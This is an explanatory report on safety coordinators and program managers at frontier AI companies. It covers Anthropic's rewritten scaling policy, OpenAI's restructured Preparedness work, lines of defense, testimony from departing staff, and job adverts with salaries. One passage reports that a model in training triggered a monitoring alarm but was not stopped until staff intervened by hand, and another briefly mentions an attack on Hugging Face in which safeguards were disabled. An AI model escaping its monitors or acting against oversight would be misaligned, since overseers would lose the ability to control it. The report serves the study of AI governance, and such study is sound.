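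GovAI was less worried about this than some other critics because it already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and because the old policy had an escape clause. The first version of that clause covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. If a coordinator had relied on the threat of a pause, leadership could have waived the requirement to pause.

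Karnofsky argues that the threat was never the main source of leverage. He thinks the old RSP worked mostly because everybody at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared its safety goals and that leadership supported them, even though people did not sacrifice every other objective to meet them. Anyone who endangered a goal met resistance and might have to explain themselves to someone senior. He expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to keep motivating people. He also thinks an ambitious but achievable goal motivates people better than an impossible one, just as a runner may do better chasing a personal record than a world record. He calls the question open, and colleagues at Anthropic have debated it too.

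Evidence from the Roadmap is mixed. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal early without any threat of a pause, but it postponed one goal and retired another that it had only partly met. Those decisions may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company can set aside a soft goal for another priority.

The most informative test came in November. Version 3.0 sets its research threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which, according to GovAI, is how Anthropic had previously defined the highest research threshold in its old policy. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has adjusted the definition twice since then. Under the old policy, the November announcement would probably have obliged the company to show that it could protect its models from state-backed thieves, or else to stop. Under the new one, it created no new tasks. Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic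 admitted something it would once have been under great pressure to deny. Critics can answer that the admission required little of the company. Three weeks later, Amodei did delay the next model's pretraining, but that was his choice, and no coordinator could have required it.

Softer commitments probably take away little of the coordinator's daily influence, because missing a date still embarrasses the person responsible for it. They weaken the coordinator mainly when a safeguard is far behind schedule and the company badly wants to release the model, which is when a firm rule would help most.

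GovAI suggests firmer commitments that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap goals, and Board approval before it deploys models above a given level of ability. A staffing minimum would especially help a coordinator. If a team lost half its engineers to a product launch and fell below the minimum, the coordinator could report that Anthropic was breaking a commitment, without waiting months to see whether the team missed its deadline.

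The coordinator's influence also depends a lot on the company. Karnofsky acknowledges that these policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. He thinks a company with little interest in reducing risk would abandon a strict commitment as soon as it became burdensome. If he is right, a coordinator at such a company will have little influence under either kind of policy.

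### The reorganization of OpenAI's Preparedness work

A coordinator's influence also depends on where the safety staff sit in the company. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had a central team for assessing catastrophic risks.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on August 18, telling The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

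The two sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI had not previously named the executive they report to. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and it came ahead of an expected stock market listing. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

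It was one of several changes to OpenAI's safety organization that month. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company had also put safety and research together under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Jain replaced him.

OpenAI had divided up its preparedness work before. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared it, each focused on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards. The company had also brought all governance under the SAG. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the SAG at the time, was in practice leading the governance work, including judging which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI later appointed Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, and then changed the arrangement again.

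| Head of Preparedness | Left the role | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | July 2024 | Moved to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About March 2025 | Moved to healthcare applications and announced it himself some weeks later |
| Dylan Scandinaro | July 2026 | Moved to work on self-improving AI |

Candela held the job for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five. Under OpenAI's framework, SAG members serve one-year terms. A program manager who stayed for two years could therefore have known more about past promises than anyone in charge of keeping them. That gives the program manager some influence, but also makes the company dependent on one person's memory unless the commitments tracker is good.

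### A central team or embedded owners

A central team can see how separate problems combine. The Hugging Face attack in July involved an underestimated model, disabled safeguards and a lack of monitoring. An expert in cybersecurity tests might have known only about the model, but somebody responsible for all the risks could have asked what would happen if the model did well on a test run with the safeguards off.

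A central team also gives outsiders and staff somebody to hold responsible. The Next Web argues that under the old structure a named team made decisions about critical thresholds, whereas the new one leaves those decisions to senior people within the teams that ship the product. A central team can also apply the same standard of evidence to every subject. Without one, the biology owner might treat "we can't rule it out" as crossing a threshold while the cybersecurity owner waits for proof.

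The case for embedded owners is that they are closer to the work. An owner who sits with the researchers may hear about a new training method weeks before a central team does, and can ask for a change while it is still easy to make. The Next Web concedes that staff in a central function can end up filing warnings without acting on them. Many security organizations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason and described the change as an improvement.

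The events at OpenAI don't settle the question. The Hugging Face attack happened while the central team still existed, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after the reorganization. The Next Web finds it troubling that the team most associated with restraint was gone before the August decision, but accepts that something inside OpenAI still held the model back. OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the new structure helped or the old team's work was still having an effect.

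The two structures can also be combined. Owners inside the research and product teams could assess their own subjects, while a small central group keeps a single risk table, compares standards of evidence and looks for risks that fall between subjects. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement was similar on paper, with the SAG at the center. But a committee that meets to review evidence sees mainly what others bring to it, so someone, probably a coordinator, still has to do the central work between meetings.

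### Lines of defense

Banks and other large companies often organize risk management into three lines of defense, so that the people who profit from taking a risk are not the only ones who judge whether it is acceptable.

| Line | Usual job | Closest match at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Takes the risk and runs the controls | Researchers, product teams and safeguards engineers |
| Second | Sets standards, monitors the first line and challenges it | Policy owners, coordinators, OpenAI's SAG and much of the RSO's job |
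| Third | Audits the other two and reports to the board | Internal audit; at Anthropic, the yearly outside compliance review does part of this |

In the three lines model, if the owner of biological risk sits in a research team, runs the tests and also judges whether the results are acceptable, that person is doing the work of both the first and second lines. Reporting to the head of safety gives the owner some independence from product managers. But because OpenAI merged safety with research, the owner may have less independence from the research leaders, who also want to train the next model.

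Anthropic's structure has a similar weakness. The RSO interprets the policy and monitors compliance, which is second-line work, but also helps approve deployments. An executive who has just approved a model may find it hard to report that the approval broke the rules. The rule that complaints about the RSO must reach a Board member solves only part of this problem.

The third line, internal audit, is the least developed, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored leave it out. Without auditors, the second line has to check its own work, and if a coordinator wrongly marks a tracker entry as complete, the error may go uncorrected.

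A coordinator's real reporting line is to whoever sets their pay and promotion. If that is the executive in charge of launches, the coordinator can still track tasks well but will find it harder to write that a launch isn't ready. Direct access to the Board's safety committee would help, even if they seldom used it, because managers would know that the coordinator could take an ignored warning there.

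More separation isn't always better. A second line that never meets the engineers will learn about problems late and may ask for controls that don't work. The jailbreak effort at Anthropic depended on people in the RSO's office talking constantly to the teams that ran the classifiers. It is sensible to have the coordinator sit with those teams every day while somebody else decides the coordinator's promotion.

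### What leadership can still do

A coordinator can use all these levers well and still not change the outcome, because leaders can reject the advice, as OpenAI's framework expressly allows. Leaders can also withhold resources from the work. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company disbanded it in May 2024, and Obsolete recounts a report by Fortune that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

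Leaders can also rewrite the policy. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". A coordinator who had tracked that promise would have had to close the entry, even if they thought the tests were useful.

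Safety frameworks take effort to rewrite, which protects them somewhat. Karnofsky first pushed for the new RSP in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted. He thinks making such changes should be somewhat difficult, though less so than it was for him. Smaller changes go through faster, as when Anthropic revised its research threshold a week before the coverage date of its August report. A coordinator can't veto such a change, but can make sure the Board sees the old and new wording side by side and knows which pending decision the change would affect.

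The rewrite is also the largest documented effect anyone in this kind of role has had. An adviser who had no vote on the decision persuaded Anthropic to replace its best-known commitment with public reports and goals. Whether people find this encouraging will depend on whether they think the new policy is better or weaker. Few program managers could expect decision-makers to listen to them as closely, since most did not help invent the policy they run.

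### Accounts by other staff

Robinson's job at OpenAI was closer to ordinary coordinating work than Karnofsky's was. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in his three and a half years at the company. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes him as the link between the teams that built the models and the interested public. He worked closely enough with those teams to explain what they were doing, though he was not a programmer or data scientist.

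Robinson left because he thought OpenAI was not careful enough. In his resignation essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company had succeeded through trial and error and that the harm from errors was now growing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

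David Robinson's account suggests limits to what documents can do. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework and overseen its system cards, yet he attributed the problem to the company's culture rather than to a missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He called that culture broken in an interview with NPR (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside.

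According to 新智元's summary of the essay, some time after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model in training, but the system did not shut the model down. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. An alarm gives a coordinator or an engineer influence only if someone on duty can act on it and knows they are allowed to.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some recent evidence for the last claim: OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared because the model fell short of its safety bar. Robinson's framework may have helped produce decisions like that one, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it reached them.

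Like most people who resign in protest, Robinson is a biased witness. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo piece, found him more reliable than most because Robinson had doubted both the grandest hopes and the worst fears about AI when he joined the company in 2023, and had since changed his mind about the fears. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there.

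Other testimony is weaker evidence because it is about who had authority and doesn't show whether a program manager ever changed a launch. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, said when he left in 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products". A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power.

There is little direct evidence of how much influence the coordinating work brings. Karnofsky and Robinson were both senior, and each wrote to explain his own decision, Karnofsky's to rewrite a policy and Robinson's to resign. Program managers have published almost nothing, probably in large part because of confidentiality. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason he left in 2024.

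Companies could supply better evidence without revealing secrets. OpenAI already documents the SAG's recommendations, so it could publish how many releases the group reviewed in a year, how often it asked for new conditions, and how often leadership rejected its advice. Anthropic could do the same for the conditions attached to its own launches. A company that reported no rejected advice might have staff who are persuasive or staff who are cautious about what they recommend, so outsiders would also need a few examples of conditions that the business had resisted.

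## Backgrounds, hiring requirements and pay

Companies hire coordinators from several professions and have not settled on the best one. In 2024, Anthropic wanted a risk manager with safety engineering knowledge to work on its RSP. In January 2026 it wanted a flexible generalist, and by July it was looking for someone with at least eight years in compliance or governance. Pay ranges from about $120,000 to $445,000 a year.

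Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also advertised related jobs. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* gets the classifiers running on every platform at each launch. Its *Research Operations, External Artifacts* role is to get system cards written, and Anthropic has also advertised a version for Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's *Senior Strategic Portfolio Manager, Frontier Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026) handles planning and budgets for the vice president of safety and alignment.

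| Date | Company and job | Experience | Technical depth | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | No set number of years; a flexible generalist | Understands catastrophic AI risks or can learn quickly | $190,000–285,000 |
| March 2026 | Microsoft, Technical Program Manager, Responsible AI | AI policy, AI governance or similar | Can spot new risks in technical specifications | $119,800–274,800 |
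| May 2026 | OpenAI, Program Manager, Safety | Graduate degree or equivalent experience; long record of complex projects | Has worked well with engineers and researchers | $162,000–240,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness | 8+ years in program management, safety operations or similar | Proficient understanding of AI and its safety problems | $189,000–258,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | 8+ years running high-stakes compliance or governance programs | Can read a technical evaluation report | $190,000–235,000 |
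| July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Senior Strategic Portfolio Manager | 8 years in program management; 8 years leading programs across time zones | Knowledge of language models is a plus | $252,000–275,000 |
| Undated | Google DeepMind, Governance Manager | 7 years in policy, national security or AI; 3 years on frontier AI safety | Experience with outside testing is a plus | $188,000–205,000 |
| Undated | OpenAI, Research Program Manager, Governance | Has led complex work across teams | Can question evaluations and risk assessments | $239,000–328,000 |
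| Undated | OpenAI, Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards | Strong record with technical programs | High, for example in system design or cloud platforms | $207,000–445,000 |
| Undated | OpenAI, Technical Program Manager, Strategic Initiatives | Advanced science degree or a record in engineering | High | $257,000–445,000 |
| Undated | Anthropic, Technical Program Manager, Safeguards | Several years with AI systems in live products | High, including how models run at scale | $290,000–365,000 |
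| Undated | Anthropic, Research Operations, External Artifacts | Strong record in project management and technical writing | Understands language models conceptually; can read a results table | $260,000–310,000 |

These are base salaries, and most of the companies add equity. Google also sets a target bonus of 20% for the portfolio manager and 15% for the governance manager, whose pay would then be about $216,000–236,000. The governance job is in London, but Google lists only US pay for it, so a London hire may earn a different amount.

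A wide pay range usually covers several levels of seniority. OpenAI advertised several openings for technical program managers in safeguards together and warned that their scope would vary by level, so most hires should expect less than $445,000. In the San Francisco Bay Area and New York, Microsoft lists $158,400–258,000 for the lower of two levels and $188,000–304,200 for the higher.

### What the higher salaries buy

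Technical depth appears to raise pay the most. The lowest salary for Anthropic's safeguards manager is $55,000 above the highest it offered its RSP program manager in July. The safeguards manager must weigh how much computing power the classifiers use against how much they slow the product down, and works early mornings and late evenings during launches when necessary.

Companies may also pay more for judgement about the substance of a decision. OpenAI's governance program manager, who frames questions and drafts recommendations, starts at $239,000, which is $1,000 below the most its safety program manager can earn. Anthropic's research operations job starts $25,000 above the July maximum for the RSP job and requires no minimum years of experience. It probably pays well because few people can both chase dozens of researchers for drafts and notice when an argument is wrong.

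The tendency for policy owners to earn more than coordinators is weaker at Google DeepMind. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a public job list, shows $207,000–300,000 for the research scientist who works on the Frontier Safety Framework itself and $256,000–279,000 for a technical program manager there.

### Anthropic's two adverts for the same job

Anthropic posted the first advert on January 16, 2026, 39 days before version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. The company wanted a "pragmatic generalist" who would learn what the security, alignment and safeguards teams were struggling with and help them find practical ways to reduce risk. The new hire's team also proposed changes to the policy. The advert described "ambitious but achievable goals", and Anthropic published goals of that kind in February as the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

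By July the new policy was in operation, with Risk Reports to publish and Roadmap dates to meet. The job kept its title but had shifted from shaping the policy toward running it. Anthropic now wanted someone who had run programs "where missing a step had real external consequences", such as regulatory operations or launch reviews, and who would bring in the policy owners when a decision was needed.

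The bottom of the salary range stayed at $190,000 while the top fell by $50,000. This lowered the midpoint from $237,500 to $212,500, or about 11%, even though Anthropic asked for more experience. The company hasn't explained the change. The January range may have included more senior levels, or Anthropic may pay less for running a process than for shaping one. Experienced compliance managers are also probably easier to find than generalists who understand catastrophic AI risk well.

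Anthropic counts knowledge of the RSP or of the company's launch process as an advantage, which favors people who already work there. Outsiders can at least read the RSP, its changelog and the Roadmap archive, which are all public.

### Showing the skills that the adverts repeat

Anthropic wants coordinators who can ask the right clarifying questions about a technical report, and OpenAI wants people who know when they need deeper expertise. A candidate can practice reading evaluation reports with Anthropic's short February 2026 chapter on automated research, writing down their questions and then comparing them with METR's review. Someone who asked "What happened to the people who didn't answer the staff survey?" would have found one of METR's criticisms without any programming.

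Candidates can show that they can write a decision memo by writing one about a public case, such as OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026. Most can't share the memos they wrote for an employer, and bringing a confidential one to an interview would count against them because the job involves keeping secrets. A candidate could write the one-page memo that OpenAI's leaders needed on August 7, setting out the test results, what was still uncertain, and the consequences of halting all work on the model or only the riskiest part. OpenAI published what it did next, so an interviewer can check whether the memo covered the option the company chose.

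**Holding a process under a deadline.** Anthropic wants people who can "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic". The best evidence is an example from past work, with dates. Suppose a privacy manager at a hospital software company learns four weeks before a launch that one supplier can't delete patient records on request. She tells the executive in charge the same day and offers two options. The company launches without that supplier and adds it two months later. If she had blocked the whole launch or let it go ahead unchanged, the example would show only one of the two qualities Anthropic wants. A reference from someone who disagreed with her at the time would be especially convincing.

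Anthropic lists the ability to get work from people who don't report to you among the minimum qualifications for its system card job. Having edited a long document written by many people is good evidence of this ability, particularly if the candidate can describe a disagreement between two contributors and how he or she found out who was right.

Meta values people who have redesigned their work around AI tools. For its Risk Report job, Anthropic prefers candidates who are comfortable with such tools but don't substitute them for their own judgement. A candidate could demonstrate both by having a model extract every commitment from the RSP into a tracker, checking the result by hand, and showing the interviewer which entries the model got wrong.

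### What each feeder career contributes

**Technical program management.** People from this field know how to plan a launch with many dependencies. They may lack practice with evidence that stays uncertain, because a software feature usually either works or doesn't, while experts may still disagree about a model's abilities on launch day. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Technical Program Manager, Safety, Alignment and Collaboration, DeepMind*, asks for eight years of program management and prefers people who understand how machine learning differs from ordinary software. An Anthropic advert for a program manager to organize evaluations sets a lower minimum of five years.

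Regulatory compliance is the background that most closely matches Anthropic's July advert. A compliance manager already knows how to collect evidence, meet outside deadlines and prepare papers for a board or auditor. Anthropic also values experience with regulatory submissions and clinical reporting for its system card job, so experience assembling drug applications would be useful. Someone from this field would have to learn how model tests work and get used to a company that writes its own rules and changes them often.

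**Trust and safety** teams deal with abuse on online platforms. Their staff are used to people who deliberately evade filters, and to the trade-off between missing harmful content and blocking harmless users. OpenAI asks for strong knowledge of content moderation in its advert for a safety program manager. The hard part for people from this background is adjusting to rare disasters, because a moderation team can tune a filter using last month's mistakes, but there is no large set of past AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from.

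**Security and privacy assurance.** People in this field check that a company's claims about its systems are true. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance*, a job paying $216,000–240,000, makes sure that products meet security, privacy and compliance requirements at launch and afterward. OpenAI says the job isn't about supporting standard security audits. It wants someone who can build checks into developers' tools, which is a higher technical bar than many compliance jobs set. The habit of linking each claim to a verifiable control would have helped with Anthropic's contractor gap.

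Meta has recruited for a similar role, *Program Manager, Security Risk Program*, which includes designing one risk assessment process for AI launches that its security, privacy, legal and product teams share. Someone from this background would still have to learn what a capability threshold is and how testers decide whether a model has crossed one.

People who come from research operations already know how researchers work and when a promised draft is likely to be late. They have less experience with boards, legal duties and telling an executive that something isn't ready. For its *Research Program Manager, Alignment* role, OpenAI looks for someone to take on important safety priorities that have no other owner.

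Policy specialists can interpret vague rules and negotiate with governments. Google DeepMind also wants its governance manager to have an established network of senior officials and technical experts, which takes years to build. Anthropic's *Product Public Policy, Model Development and Research* role covers the policy side of every major model release. For a job managing outside safety partnerships, Anthropic wants people who have worked with or at testing organizations such as METR or the British and American government AI institutes. People from policy may need to learn the daily work of running a launch, including its owners, dependencies and dates, because a policy paper can usually be a week late without delaying a product.

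### Is consulting a route in?

There is little evidence that companies look for management consultants for this kind of work, though people often recommend consulting as preparation for it. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Frontier Evals*, posted on May 29, 2025. OpenAI listed consultants who focused on technology among the acceptable backgrounds, alongside product managers, technical program managers and engineers. It required only one or two years of experience, far less than most of the 2026 adverts require.

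But OpenAI's advert also listed basic Python, a working knowledge of statistics and a degree in computer science, statistics, data science or applied mathematics as ideal, though not strictly necessary. The job involved designing evaluations and analyzing their results, so the advert is evidence of demand for technically trained consultants but little evidence of demand for generalists.

Consulting does not appear in any of the 12 adverts in the table. OpenAI comes closest, since it counts experience in strategy and operations as helpful for its governance job, and former consultants often do that kind of work. A company might still hire a consultant, since consultants learn to write short memos for executives and to question specialists in unfamiliar fields.

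Consultants' weak point as candidates is a lack of operating experience. Anthropic's July advert calls for eight years of running programs with real consequences, whereas a consultant may design a bank's risk process and leave before having to deal with a missed deadline. Consultants who want this work would probably benefit from spending a few years operating such a process first. Public career histories don't strengthen the case for hiring consultants either, although few exist and short biographies often omit early jobs.

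### Documented careers

Dylan Scandinaro, who led OpenAI's Preparedness work from February to July 2026, had worked mainly in product management. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026) lists earlier work at the data company Palantir, the game software company Unity and the robotics project Everyday Robots. He was a product manager for Gemini synthetic data at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025, then spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

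Scandinaro's post was far more senior than a coordinator's. In its *Head of Preparedness* job listing, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity, more than twice the top of Anthropic's July range. It wanted deep technical expertise and experience with rigorous evaluations, because the head would lead the research and help interpret results for launch decisions. Scandinaro's career shows that a product manager can rise to such a post, but his years at two other leading AI laboratories probably helped him a lot.

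Holden Karnofsky's route is even harder to copy. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he studied voluntary safety commitments at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before joining Anthropic to work on the RSP.

He also had close personal ties to the company's leaders. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he and Dario Amodei were once roommates. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a biography of its former unpaid adviser, discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. His knowledge of safety policies is real, but because of these ties an ordinary applicant can't learn much about hiring from his case. The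 ties are also a reason for caution about his favorable account of what the RSP achieved.

Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra's career is a better guide for someone without senior contacts. She took a politics degree and received 700 job rejections, according to *Quitting OpenAI When Everyone Else Wanted In*, an episode of the BlueDot Stories podcast. A research project on digital harms with 90 women around the world changed the direction of her career. She later worked at OpenAI on red-teaming GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, then left and became an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind. At several points she held two jobs at once, and she also taught on an AI governance course run by BlueDot, which produces the podcast.

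BlueDot benefits from stories that make its courses look useful, and many people may have collected 700 rejections without ever getting a job at a company like Google DeepMind. Still, Kachra's history shows that testing models for harm can lead to a safety management job without a technical degree. OpenAI's David Robinson wasn't a programmer either.

### What career organizations advise

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, has recommended jobs at leading AI companies in several of its career reviews. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* explains that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens at these companies. The article describes the industry as of summer 2024, and the companies' conduct may have changed since.

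*What should you do next?*, newer guidance from 80,000 Hours, is for people already inside these companies. It warns that their rare expertise and influence may disappear soon and offers personal advice on how to use them. One of its examples is Jade Leung, a former governance lead at OpenAI. The warning gives coordinators a reason to think early about where else their experience would be useful, such as at an outside evaluator or a government institute.

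Karnofsky was more optimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, arguing that safety work has changed from frustrating conceptual problems into practical ones, where "you'll know if you solved it". This is true of some of a coordinator's tasks, such as testing whether a classifier runs on a given channel, but less true of writing memos, since it is hard to tell whether a clearer memo prevented a bad launch.

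Candidates who fall short on years of experience should probably apply anyway. Anthropic encourages this, and several of the companies accept equivalent experience in place of a degree. In its January application form, Anthropic told candidates that it highly valued their answer on why they wanted to work there, and that good answers often ran to 200–400 words. A candidate could use part of that answer to describe a time they resisted pressure to compromise a process.
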